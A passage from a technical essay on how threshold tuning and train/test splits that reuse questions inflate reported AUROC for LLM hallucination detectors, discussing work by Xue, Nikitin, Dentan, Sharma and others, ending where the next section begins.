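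Temperature also affects $r$. Miller points out that lowering it to zero can turn noise between answers into differences between questions. In his example, an LLM that always gives its most probable answer gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The question part rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the answer part disappears, so $r$ is 1 even with one answer per question. This matters for semantic entropy because Farquhar and colleagues and Xue and colleagues grade an answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1. A second answer at that temperature will mostly repeat the first, so its label will mostly be the same. The detector score is computed from ten high-temperature samples, which still vary, so $r$ for the detector stays below 1.

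The value of $r$ may also be smaller, because tuning responds only to differences between configurations. A set of easy questions raises every configuration's score and gives none an advantage, so the relevant $r$ is the share of question luck in the differences between scores. Wang measured the noise in such differences for many pairs of LLMs and found that noise from the answers (prediction noise) usually exceeds noise from the questions (data noise). On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions is typically less than half the standard error from the answers. With one answer per question, that implies an $r$ below 0.2. When Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the ratio was about one to six, which would make $r$ about 0.03.

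These figures probably understate $r$ for hallucination detectors. Two LLMs write separate answers to each question, but two configurations of a detector usually score the same answer. An unusual answer therefore affects both configurations, and much of the answer noise cancels when they are compared. Even if $r$ is 0.2 with one answer per question, it rises to 0.71 with ten. So the third premise is safe when there are many answers per question or the temperature is near zero, but we can't determine from theory alone how much of the luck carries over when each question gets only one new answer.

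### Why similar configurations count as fewer

The formula treats all $K$ configurations as unrelated, but most grids of settings contain near-duplicates. If two thresholds classify only 1% of 400 answers differently, their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, and the standard error of the difference is at most 0.5 points. For two unrelated configurations with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The errors of the two thresholds correlate at about 0.97, so reporting the better of the two raises the score by chance only slightly.

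AUROCs behave similarly. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate the correlation between two AUROCs computed on the same patients and uses that correlation to reduce the standard error of their difference.

To add this to the model, let the errors of any two configurations correlate at $\rho$. Each error then has a part that is common to all configurations, with a share $\rho$ of the variance, and a part of its own. The common part doesn't influence the choice and averages out to zero, so only the configuration's own part contributes to the inflation:

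$$r\, s\, \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_K .$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the square root is 0.32, and the expected maximum for 20 configurations falls from 1.87 to 0.59, about the value for two unrelated configurations. With $r = 0.8$, the inflation drops from 0.033 to 0.010. This is one reason to expect little inflation from fine grids of thresholds, and Xue and colleagues measured a small gap for their two-threshold detector.

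Settings that can vary separately have the opposite effect. Cawley and Talbot compared a kernel that uses one width for all input features with one that uses a separate width for each. The flexible kernel can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible kernel improved the tuning criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), but the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. Across the 13 datasets in the comparison, it was significantly better than the simple kernel on only one and significantly worse on most.

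For least squares regression, Rosset and Tibshirani calculate exactly how much reusing the training responses lowers the error. With $p$ coefficients, $n$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error on the training responses is on average $2\sigma^2 p/n$ lower than the error on new responses at the same inputs. New responses remove this part of the optimism, but the excess error at new inputs (the Random-X error minus the Same-X error) remains. The part due to reuse grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, which is a problem for a classifier with thousands of coefficients and a few hundred labels. Such a classifier may also memorise individual questions, an effect that the model with $K$ configurations doesn't cover.

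Papers that report only AUROC can still have something to tune, even though thresholds don't affect AUROC. A researcher who runs semantic entropy with its other settings fixed in advance has one configuration, and the expected maximum for $K = 1$ is zero. But one who trains classifiers on five layers of an LLM and keeps the best has five, and the table gives up to 0.026 for that choice. The actual figure is likely to be lower because classifiers on nearby layers tend to make similar mistakes.

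### When the gap between two designs equals the optimism

Comparing same-question with different-question calibration can reveal optimism, which an experimenter can't observe directly because it depends on expected performance on all possible new questions.

Suppose that both calibration sets contain 400 questions drawn at random from the same population, with the same number of fresh answers per question. The two sets then have the same distribution, so the tuning procedure is equally likely to pick any given configuration in either design, and its choice has the same expected performance on new questions, $v$. In the different-question design, the test questions had no influence on the choice, so the expected test score is $v$. In the same-question design, the expected test score is $v$ plus the optimism, so the expected gap between the two scores is exactly the optimism.

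Unlike the formula with $K$ configurations, this argument doesn't require equally good configurations or normal errors. It also implies that, with calibration sets of equal size, same-question and different-question calibration give users equally good configurations on average, and only the score reported after same-question calibration is too high.

The argument fails if one design produces better configurations than the other. If a researcher calibrates on all 800 test questions in one design and on 200 separate questions in the other, the smaller set will tend to give a worse configuration. If that configuration is worse by 0.01 on new questions, the gap exceeds the optimism by 0.01. Cawley and Talbot's 13-dataset comparison may have a little of this problem, because their stricter protocol tunes on nine tenths of the data while the other protocol tunes on all of it.

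Answer-level splits also cover more questions in training. With ten answers per question and three quarters of the answers in training, a question-level split trains on 75% of the questions, while an answer-level split trains on the same number of answers from almost 100% of the questions. This variety may produce a better classifier, and that part of the answer-level split's advantage would be real.

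Cawley and Talbot found a gap between protocols even without reusing test data. They again compared the median shortcut with fresh tuning, this time on artificial data, with 100 training sets and a test set, none of which shared any points. The shortcut still gave a significantly lower error. Its settings were better because taking the median of five separate tunings reduced the effect of chance. Cawley and Talbot still call the result biased, because it overstates the performance someone with a single training set would get.

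Even with matched designs, the gap equals the optimism only on average. If the two designs choose unrelated configurations, the difference between their AUROCs on the same 400 test answers has a standard error of about 0.03. If the true optimism is 0.01, a single experiment could easily show no gap or a reversed one.

### Label errors that occur in both sets

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If a reference answer is wrong, or a judge accepts "Sydney" every time, a configuration gets credit for the same false verdict in both sets.

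Scattered labeling errors of this kind add little to the reported score. Suppose 12 of 400 questions have wrong labels, and a researcher picks the best of 20 unrelated configurations that are right on 80% of the other questions. On the 12, each configuration has an even chance of agreeing with the label. The winner will score about 15 answers above average in calibration, but only about 0.7 of those will come from the wrong labels. If the LLM repeats its answers and the configuration repeats its verdicts, the winner gains the same 0.7 in the test, which raises the reported accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Different-question calibration removes this gain because the mislabeled test questions weren't used to choose the configuration.

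A grader with a consistent bias is a bigger problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared human judgements with labels from GPT-4o-mini and from ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference. Three people judged whether each of 200 answers from the LLM Mistral 7B was correct. About 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled as wrong were wrong according to the human consensus, compared with 40% for ROUGE. These figures imply higher error rates than usual because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

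The choice of labels can change the reported score far more than any inflation in the table. With the same LLM and questions from Google searches, a detector based on perplexity (how low a probability the LLM assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper attributes part of ROUGE's unreliability to its sensitivity to answer length, and finds that simple measures of length can rival much more elaborate detectors.

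If ROUGE marks long answers as wrong regardless of content, tuning will favour configurations that respond to length. Calibrating on different questions removes only the errors tied to particular questions, such as a wrong reference answer or a judge's repeated misreading of one name. It doesn't remove the length bias, which also affects the other questions.

*The Illusion of Progress* compares labelling methods on one set of answers at a time, so it doesn't measure how much repeated errors add to a score after same-question calibration. A researcher could measure this by having people regrade the test answers without the reference list and checking how much of the advantage of same-question calibration disappears.

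## The direct comparison for detectors with two thresholds

Xue and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) come closest to measuring a hallucination detector's optimism directly. They run one detector with both same-question and different-question calibration, with 400 answers in each set. The comparison takes up only a few sentences because the paper is mainly about how to save money when a second LLM checks the first.

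### Clear cases and a middle band

The detector checks the answers of one LLM, the target, and can consult a second LLM, the verifier. It samples ten answers from the target at a temperature of 1.0 and puts their entailment grades into a ten-by-ten table, the self-entailment matrix. It then computes the mean pairwise distance, or self distance. The detector accepts the answer if the self distance is below a threshold $t_1$ and flags it as a hallucination if the self distance is above a higher threshold $t^*$.

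Anything in between goes to the verifier, which answers the same question ten times. The entailment model then grades the 100 pairs of one target answer and one verifier answer. The cross distance is one minus the average grade, and the detector flags the answer if this distance is at least $t_2$.

An example from Xue and colleagues shows what the verifier can add. When asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples and Chris Rea, the right answer, in one. If every grade were 0 or 1, 82 of the 100 pairs would agree and the self distance would be 0.18, close to the 0.183 they measured. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B, gave Chris Rea all ten times, so only one target answer in ten agrees with it, and the cross distance was 0.922.

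Suppose the answer under test is also "Elkie Brooks". With $t_1$ at 0.20, the detector accepts it without calling the verifier. With $t_1$ at 0.15 and $t^*$ well above that, the detector calls the verifier and then flags the answer at any $t_2$ up to 0.922. Same-question calibration can help here because "Elkie Brooks" would probably be the most common answer in fresh samples too. The calibration set would then give the researcher a reason to keep $t_1$ low, which would also catch the error in the test.

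The labels set only two of the three thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The user first decides what share $p$ of the questions the verifier may see, which caps the computation. For any $t_1$, the third threshold $t^*$ is then the value that leaves a share $p$ of the self distances between $t_1$ and $t^*$, and finding it takes no labels. In the second stage, Xue and colleagues use the cross distance alone instead of their weighted mix of self and cross distance, partly because this avoids tuning the weight.

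### Why two thresholds give no single ROC curve

With one threshold, each false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that the detector flags) goes with one detection rate (the share of hallucinated answers that it flags). With two thresholds, different pairs can have the same false-alarm rate and different detection rates. Take these eight invented answers, in order of their self distance:

| Self distance | Cross distance | Label |
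|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Correct |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | Hallucinated |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | Correct |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | Correct |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | Hallucinated |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | Correct |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | Hallucinated |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | Hallucinated |

Suppose the detector can send half of the eight answers to the verifier and $t_2$ is 0.5. With $t_1$ at 0.08, the detector accepts the first answer, sends the next four to the verifier and flags the last three. It also flags the two hallucinated answers among the four it sent, so it catches all four hallucinations with one false alarm. With $t_1$ at 0.15, it accepts the first two answers, sends the next four to the verifier and flags the last two. It again raises one false alarm, but it misses the hallucination with a self distance of 0.10. So at a false-alarm rate of 25%, the detection rate can be 100% or 75%, depending on $t_1$.

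When every pair of thresholds is plotted this way, the points form what Xue and colleagues call a thick band. The area under a band is not defined, so they use the calibration set to find its upper edge. They run the detector on the calibration set with every combination of thresholds in a grid and record both rates. Then they divide the false-alarm axis into small intervals and keep the combination with the highest detection rate in each. They run only these combinations on the test set and compute the AUROC from the resulting points.

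In the example, the search selects $t_1 = 0.08$ over $t_1 = 0.15$ because of a single answer, the confidently repeated error in the second row. Without that answer, the two settings would do equally well. The search selects a combination this way in every interval, and tends to pick one that was lucky there. This luck always raises the selected detection rate, so averaging over the intervals doesn't cancel it, and some of it can inflate the AUROC.

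### Same and different questions on three datasets

The experiment covers SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google Search queries). Five open LLMs, from merlinite-7b to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, take turns as target and verifier, which gives 20 pairs. GPT-4 labels one low-temperature answer per question. Xue and colleagues repeat each test with five random seeds and report averages and standard deviations. They describe the gap between the oracle setting (same questions) and the practical one (different questions) as "overall small" and conclude that the thresholds transfer well.

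The gap appears only in plots of AUROC against the verifier's extra compute, where a solid curve shows results for the same questions and a dashed curve shows results for different ones. No number is given. (The extra compute is $p$, the fraction of questions sent to the verifier, times the verifier's parameter count divided by the target's, so sending half of a 13-billion-parameter LLM's questions to a 70-billion-parameter verifier gives 2.7.) Readers can see from such curves whether a gap is large or small, but can hardly tell 0.005 from 0.015. The plots also show gains of up to about 0.10 from adding a verifier, so an optimism of 0.01 would look small even though it would be a tenth of such a gain.

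The 20 pairs and three datasets give 60 comparisons between the two designs. Averaging the 60 differences would have given a much more precise estimate than any single difference, even though the comparisons share LLMs and questions.

Still, the design had a fair chance of showing an effect from the overlap, because at an answer temperature of 0.1 the labels in the same-question calibration set must nearly match the test labels. The inflation formula also predicts a small gap for a grid like this, where neighbouring combinations of thresholds give nearly the same verdicts.

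The share $p$ of questions sent to the verifier is a further setting, and Xue and colleagues report results across a range of values. When the verifier is stronger than the target, AUROC keeps rising with $p$. With a weaker verifier, it rises and then falls. For the strongest verifier, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they report the largest gain over all values of $p$, which averages 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. To keep 95% of that gain, the detector has to send between 72% and 86.5% of the questions to the verifier, depending on the dataset. Because the largest gain is a maximum over test results, it includes some oracle tuning even when the thresholds come from different questions. The effect is probably slight, because similar values of $p$ send mostly the same questions to the verifier.

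### A ceiling learned from labels

The plots also contain a horizontal line for the supervised ceiling, which Xue and colleagues call an oracle too. It comes from a two-layer graph convolutional network, a neural network in which the sampled answers are points and the grades are links between them. The researchers train it on entailment matrices and their labels, with or without the verifier's part.

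In the oracle setting, the thresholds are tuned using the true labels of the test questions, but the detector still judges each answer by comparing two distances with a few cut-offs. The network can learn a much wider range of functions, such as one that treats cases where one answer disagrees with the rest differently from an even split.

It is unclear whether the ceiling also involves oracle tuning. The network's training and test samples were drawn independently, but Xue and colleagues don't rule out that they are different answers to the same questions. If the questions did overlap, the network could have adapted to them, and the ceiling would be too high for new questions. The ceiling could also be too low, because a network that learns from a limited number of labels may miss the best function. A method that reaches the ceiling therefore hasn't necessarily used all the information in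 the matrix.

Xue and colleagues use the ceiling to support one of their main arguments, that methods using only the target's own samples have little left to gain. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, with three target LLMs, the best existing method came very close to the network. But the plots include methods with several hyperparameter values each, and the best one varied across combinations of LLM and dataset. Taking the highest test score each time is tuning on the test answers, and it makes the gap to the ceiling look smaller than it would be for a user who has to choose in advance. The paper partly allows for this by adding that existing methods do especially well when there is enough validation data to choose the method and its hyperparameters.

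Adding the verifier's answers raised the ceiling, sometimes even when the verifier was weaker than the target. The two-stage detector came close to this higher ceiling as well. If this ceiling is roughly right, a detector with many more settings would have little to gain on these datasets, and the extra settings would mainly give it more chances to score well by luck.

### What the theorem guarantees

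Xue and colleagues also prove a result about thresholds chosen from a finite grid, Theorem 5.1 in their paper. Let $K$ be the number of threshold combinations in the grid, and let $n$ be the number of hallucinated or of correct answers in the calibration set, whichever is smaller. With probability at least $(1 - 2/K)^2$,

$$A_{\text{test}} \ge A_{\text{cal}} - 2\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{n}},$$

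where $A_{\text{cal}}$ is the AUROC on the calibration set and $A_{\text{test}}$ is the true AUROC of the chosen thresholds. The true false-alarm rate also stays within $\epsilon$ of the intended one.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. For a single combination of thresholds, the measured detection rate differs from the true rate by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$. The search could end on any of the $K$ combinations, so the proof adds up the bounds for all of them. With the $\epsilon$ above, the sum is $2K \cdot K^{-2} = 2/K$. The same argument applies to the false-alarm rate, which is why the probability in the theorem is a square. If every point on the ROC curve moves by at most $\epsilon$ vertically and $\epsilon$ horizontally, the area under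 the curve shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$.

To see what this amounts to, suppose the grid has 20 values for each threshold and the 400 calibration answers include 200 of each kind. Then $\ln K$ is 5.99, $\epsilon$ is 0.17 and the permitted loss of AUROC is 0.35. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on the calibration set could have a true AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, without violating the theorem. Other grids do no better:

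| Grid | $\epsilon$ with 200 answers per class | Permitted AUROC loss | Answers per class needed for a loss of 0.05 | Probability that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 5,200 | 85% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 9,600 | 99% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 14,700 | over 99.9% |

Most of the slack would be there even without tuning. For a single combination fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality at the middle row's confidence level allows an error of 0.12 in each rate. Real errors are usually far smaller. A detection rate of 80%, measured on 200 answers, has a standard error of 0.028, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.17 is about six standard errors. The proof adds more slack by summing the failure probabilities of all 400 combinations as if each could fail separately, although neighbouring combinations agree on nearly every answer.

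So the claim that the thresholds transfer rests on the experiment. The theorem's bound on the loss follows the right pattern, growing very slowly with the size of the grid and shrinking with the square root of the number of answers, but at 400 answers it would allow almost any result. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between the two designs, because its guarantee is about the whole population of questions and is the same whether or not the calibration questions reappear in the test set. It doesn't limit how much a test on the calibration questions can overstate performance.

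The proof assumes that the calibration answers of each kind are independent draws from one distribution. This holds for one answer to each of 400 randomly chosen questions, but not for ten answers to each of 40 questions. If the LLM mostly repeated itself, those 40 questions would in effect give only about 20 answers of each kind. Then $\epsilon$ would be 0.55 and the permitted loss would exceed 1, so there would be no guarantee. The proof also requires candidate thresholds fixed before looking at the data, whereas $t^*$ depends on the self distances of the answers. With 400 answers, that probably matters little.

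### Default and tuned settings for kernel language entropy

Two other papers tested detectors with few settings, but neither compared calibrating on the same questions with calibrating on different ones. The older paper, *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), examined whether tuning its detector on labels was worthwhile.

Their detector links every two sampled answers with a weight. In its standard version, the weight is 2 if each answer entails the other, 1 if neither entails or contradicts the other, and 0 if they contradict each other. From these weights they compute the graph's Laplacian $L$, a matrix that describes how well connected the answers are, and then the heat kernel

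$$K_t = e^{-tL}.$$

The detector scales the kernel so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, then uses their entropy as its score. The main setting is $t$, the kernel's width.

For two sampled answers, $t$ has no effect on AUROC. The entropy falls as the weight of the link between them increases, whatever $t$ is, so the order of the scores stays the same. With more answers, the order can change. For example, one set of ten answers might all be neutral towards each other, while another splits into two groups of five, where answers agree within a group and contradict the other group. The neutral set has the higher entropy at $t = 0.1$ (2.23 against 2.19), but the divided set has the higher entropy at $t = 0.3$ (1.37 against 1.30). If the divided set belongs to a hallucination and the neutral one to a correct answer, only the larger $t$ gives the hallucination the higher score. Such reversals occur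 only when two graphs have quite different shapes but similar entropies, which may be why $t$ matters so little in practice.

Nikitin and colleagues propose a way to choose $t$ without labels. They start with a graph with no links, add links step by step and plot the entropy. If $t$ is too large, the entropy drops to nearly zero after a few links and no longer distinguishes one graph from another, so they avoid such values. Their default is 0.3.

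Nikitin and colleagues compared the default settings with settings tuned on 100 labelled samples per dataset, in 48 combinations of LLM and dataset. The two did about equally well, and the researchers recommend the defaults. They measured performance by win rate, the share of combinations in which one method beats another. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.10, so the result doesn't exclude a small benefit or loss from tuning.

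Nikitin and colleagues tuned on "a separate set of answers" but don't state whether those answers were to the same questions as the test samples. If the questions were the same, tuning had an unfair advantage and still achieved no clear improvement, which would be good evidence that oracle tuning adds little for this detector. If they were different, the experiment shows only that 100 labels weren't enough to improve on the defaults.

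Labels have also influenced the detector through the choice of kernel, even for someone who keeps the defaults. Nikitin and colleagues compared several kernels and ways of weighting the links in the same 48 combinations, and they used the test results to single out the heat kernel as the best overall. With so many combinations, though, chance variation in any one set of questions has little influence on which kernel comes first.

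### Kernel token contradiction on unseen answers

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same idea to single claims within an answer. It compares the word-pieces that the LLM considered at each step, rather than whole answers. Candidates such as "699" and "499" in a price indicate uncertainty about a fact, whereas "an" and "the" indicate uncertainty only about the wording. To tell these cases apart, the method checks whether two candidates tend to have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, because words that can replace each other often contradict each other. The detector's two main settings are the number of neighbours to compare and the width of the kernel.

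They tried 30 configurations on 698 answers with human labels. They kept the seven with the best AUROC and the seven with the best precision, a total of eight because six were on both lists. Precision here means the average share of flags that are right while the detector has found no more than 20% of the false claims. They then ran these eight unchanged on 4,673 further answers with automatic labels. They call this second set the validation set, although they used it as a test set.

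The eight configurations had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.68 on the first set, and all had about 0.75 on the second. These scores alone would give a negative optimism, but rival detectors also scored higher on the second set, so it must have been easier, or its labels better suited to detectors of this kind. A comparison with the strongest rival in AUROC is more useful. That rival is CCP, which uses an entailment model and which Dentan and colleagues ran in 18 configurations. For each detector and measure, the table gives the scores on both sets for the configuration that did best on the first.

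| Detector | Measure | 698 answers used to choose | 4,673 unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel token contradiction | AUROC | 0.680 | 0.748 |
| CCP | AUROC | 0.691 | 0.772 |
| Kernel token contradiction | Precision | 0.781 | 0.935 |
| CCP | Precision | 0.686 | 0.937 |

Kernel token contradiction was 0.012 behind CCP in AUROC on the first set and 0.024 behind on the second, where its 0.095 lead in precision disappeared. Overtuning in the choice among configurations can explain only a little of this loss, because even the weakest of its eight configurations had a precision of 0.743 on the first set, 0.058 above the best of CCP's 18. Dentan and colleagues point to errors in the automatic labels, which matter most when a detector flags only a few claims. The second set also lacks one of the two benchmarks that make up the first.

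Comparing the eight configurations with each other gives better evidence of transfer. The one with the highest AUROC on the first set came sixth on the second, but only 0.004 behind the best. The one with the highest precision came second, 0.0002 behind. Choosing a single winner on the first set would therefore have sacrificed very little. Dentan and colleagues didn't report results for the 22 rejected configurations on the second set, so it's also unclear whether the tuning helped.

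This check also used unseen answers, though perhaps to questions already seen. Both sets include answers from a benchmark called MUCH, and the paper doesn't state whether answers to the same question could be in different sets.

### Thresholds in use

A reasonable estimate of the optimism in AUROC is about 0.01 or less when a detector has two or three settings, a few hundred labelled answers are available, and the test questions come from the same dataset. The experiment by Xue and colleagues supports this most directly, and the results for the two kernel detectors are consistent with it. The 0.01 figure comes from the model of inflation, because none of the three papers reports the optimism as a number.

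AUROC doesn't show whether thresholds produce the intended false-alarm rate, which matters to anyone using the detector. Suppose a company chooses thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 10% on 200 correct calibration answers. The standard error of that rate is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 6% or 14%. When Xue and colleagues compute the test AUROC, they plot each combination of thresholds at its false-alarm rate in the test set. If a combination chosen for 10% turns out to have a rate of 14%, its point moves along the curve and the AUROC may barely change, but the company's staff would have 40% more false alarms to deal with than planned. Xue and colleagues don't report how much the false-alarm rates changed between calibration and testing, with either the same questions or different ones.

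The evidence also doesn't cover smaller calibration sets. If a company can label only 100 answers for calibration, the sampling error in each measured rate is twice as large as with 400, and the thresholds become less reliable. Testing on fresh answers to the same 100 questions would hide part of the problem. The experiment has only one labelled answer per question, and the answers are short. Xue and colleagues avoided long texts because it is hard to decide whether a long passage as a whole agrees with a reference.

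Finally, even a detector with only two thresholds can have many versions. A researcher who tries four verifiers, three distance measures and five values of $p$ has 60 versions, each with its own threshold grid. Many of these differ far more than neighbouring thresholds do, so the small gap that Xue and colleagues found for the thresholds doesn't carry over to the choice among the 60. It carries over even less to classifiers with thousands of fitted parameters, for which other researchers have measured much larger gaps.

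## Trained detectors when answers to one question fall on both sides of the split

A threshold is the same for every question, whereas a classifier with thousands of coefficients can treat answers about Australia's capital differently from answers about Canada's, because an LLM's hidden states reflect the question as well as the answer. Ten answers to one question produce similar hidden states. If most of those answers are labeled "hallucinated" in the training set, the classifier can learn to give similar states that label. It can then often label other answers to the same question in the test set correctly without detecting anything about whether they are true.

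### Recalling a question's usual label

Suppose an LLM answers 100 questions ten times each. Half the questions are hard and get nine hallucinated answers each, and the other half are easy and get one each. An answer-level split puts about three quarters of the answers in training. Most of the training answers are then hallucinated for almost every hard question and correct for almost every easy one. A classifier that relies only on which question was asked will flag all answers to the hard questions and accept all answers to the easy ones. Its accuracy on the test answers is about 90%, and its AUROC is about 0.90. With a question-level split, it does no better than chance because none of the test questions appeared in training.

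How many questions can a classifier memorise in this way? Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, uses a theorem by Cover about linear classifiers. Take $N$ points in a space with $p$ dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them, and give each point one of two labels at random. A linear classifier without a constant term can reproduce all the labels with probability

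$$C(N,p) = 2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This is 1 if $N$ is no larger than $p$, and 1/2 if $N = 2p$. If the answers to each question form a tight cluster, each question counts as one point. A linear classifier on hidden states of 4,096 numbers could then store a separate label for each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, while a single threshold could divide the questions in only 818 ways.

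Shulman studied programs that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers often cut a few long recordings into many short segments and split the segments at random between training and test sets. Shulman simulated such data with 20 features. Only one feature carried information about the class, and it allowed an accuracy of at most 65%. The other 19 contained a random offset shared by all 50 segments of a recording, so a classifier could use them to recognize the recording but not to predict the class of a new one. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with eight recordings per class.

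| Offset relative to noise | Segments split at random | Recordings kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without an offset, the classifier has no way to recognise recordings, and the scores from the two splits agree. When the offset is large, a classifier that is no better than chance on new recordings gets a perfect score on the random split. Shulman's rule of thumb is that if recordings are easy to recognise, the inflation is about as large as the best possible classifier's error rate on new recordings, which is 35% here. The gap in the last row is larger because the forest also did not isolate the one useful feature from the 19 distracting ones.

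Flexible classifiers can memorise more than Cover's formula allows. With 32 recordings per class and an offset of 2, the random split still gave 0.97, although a linear classifier on 19 features could almost never memorise 64 recordings. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise found that a neural network gained much more than a simpler detector when questions about the same person were on both sides of the split.

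In Shulman's simulation, each recording has a single label, but an LLM's ten answers to a question are often a mix of right and wrong. Memorization alone can't give a perfect score on such a mix, so hallucination detectors should gain less than the drone classifier did.

### HARP, ACT-ViT and LOTUS under both splits

Sharma and colleagues measured the gain for three detectors that train on labelled hidden states. They differ mainly in how they compress those states.

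*HARP* (2025) uses only the final layer. It separates the directions that matter most for choosing the next word from a small remainder, which the paper attributes to the LLM's reasoning. A small neural network uses this remainder (256 directions in the version that Sharma and colleagues ran) to score each word-piece of the answer, and the answer receives the highest of these scores. ACT-ViT arranges the hidden states from eight layers and 20 positions in the answer as a grid and processes them with a type of neural network developed for images.

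LOTUS, which Sharma and colleagues introduce, covers nine middle layers. For every number in the hidden state, it records the highest value across the answer's word-pieces, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. Each of these three summaries is a table $X$ with a row for each layer and a column for each feature. LOTUS compresses the table to

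$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F ,$$

where $U_L$ combines layers and $U_F$ combines features. It chooses both matrices without labels, to preserve as much of the variation in the training answers as possible. The three compressed tables contain 896 numbers in total, and a random forest of 200 trees turns these into a detector score. Only the forest uses the labels.

The experiment covers two LLMs and four datasets, with ten answers per question. An answer counts as correct if it is similar enough to a reference answer by one of two automatic measures. Sharma and colleagues used the same answers, labels, features and training procedure for both splits and averaged the results over five random divisions. Each table cell gives the AUROC for the question-level split, then for the answer-level split.

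| LLM and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 0.677 → 0.810 | 0.791 → 0.829 | 0.793 → 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 → 0.852 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.878 → 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.888 → 0.925 | 0.928 → 0.936 | 0.917 → 0.941 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 → 0.918 | 0.828 → 0.868 | 0.879 → 0.947 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.806 → 0.866 | 0.830 → 0.874 | 0.854 → 0.920 |
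| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 → 0.848 | 0.891 → 0.907 | 0.892 → 0.944 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.878 → 0.897 | 0.847 → 0.895 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 → 0.857 | 0.794 → 0.847 | 0.825 → 0.901 |

The answer-level split gave the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons. The average gain was 0.080 for HARP, 0.064 for LOTUS and 0.030 for ACT-ViT. For a detector that tunes only two thresholds, it was perhaps 0.01.

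The ranking changes in three of the eight rows. On TriviaQA with Qwen, LOTUS overtakes ACT-ViT for first place, and on TyDiQA-GP with either LLM, HARP overtakes ACT-ViT for second. The leads can also change a lot where the order stays the same. On NQ-Open with Qwen, LOTUS and ACT-ViT are tied with a question-level split, since their scores differ by 0.002 and each has a standard deviation above 0.05 across random divisions. With an answer-level split, LOTUS leads by 0.08.

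The split also affects how useful labelled training data appear to be. Lexical similarity, which measures how much wording the sampled answers share, needs no labels and has an AUROC of 0.660 on NQ-Open with Qwen. HARP's AUROC is 0.15 higher with an answer-level split but only 0.02 higher with a question-level split. HARP's published AUROC on NQ-Open with Qwen, also from an answer-level split, is 0.840.

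The number of parameters doesn't explain which detector gains most. ACT-ViT is a three-layer transformer, yet it gained less than the other two. Its training uses dropout and weight decay to reduce overfitting. These may also limit memorisation, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test this. When they gave ACT-ViT 100 positions per answer instead of 20, its gain from the answer-level split with Qwen rose from 0.040 to 0.059 on TyDiQA-GP and from 0.022 to 0.025 on TruthfulQA.

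Part of the gain may be real, because an answer-level split covers more questions in training. In another of their experiments, doubling the number of training questions while keeping the test set fixed raised LOTUS's AUROC by 0.015 to 0.026 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. An answer-level split adds only a third more questions and no more answers. The extra questions therefore probably account for roughly 0.01 of LOTUS's gains of 0.052 to 0.076 on these datasets.

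The gains may be larger because questions that the LLM never got right appear only in the test sets. This seems to be true of the answer-level split too, since its sets are nearly the same size. If so, almost every correct test answer belongs to a question that the detector has seen, and nearly all the unseen questions have only hallucinated answers. A detector could then do well by flagging answers to unfamiliar questions. If 80% of the hallucinated test answers came from unseen questions, this rule alone would have an AUROC of 0.90. The rule is useless with a question-level split, because every test question is unfamiliar. HARP and LOTUS gained most on NQ-Open with Qwen, where the question-level test set contains only about 280 correct answers and thousands of hallucinated ones. The effect might be smaller on data without questions that the LLM never got right.

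### Telling apart answers to the same question

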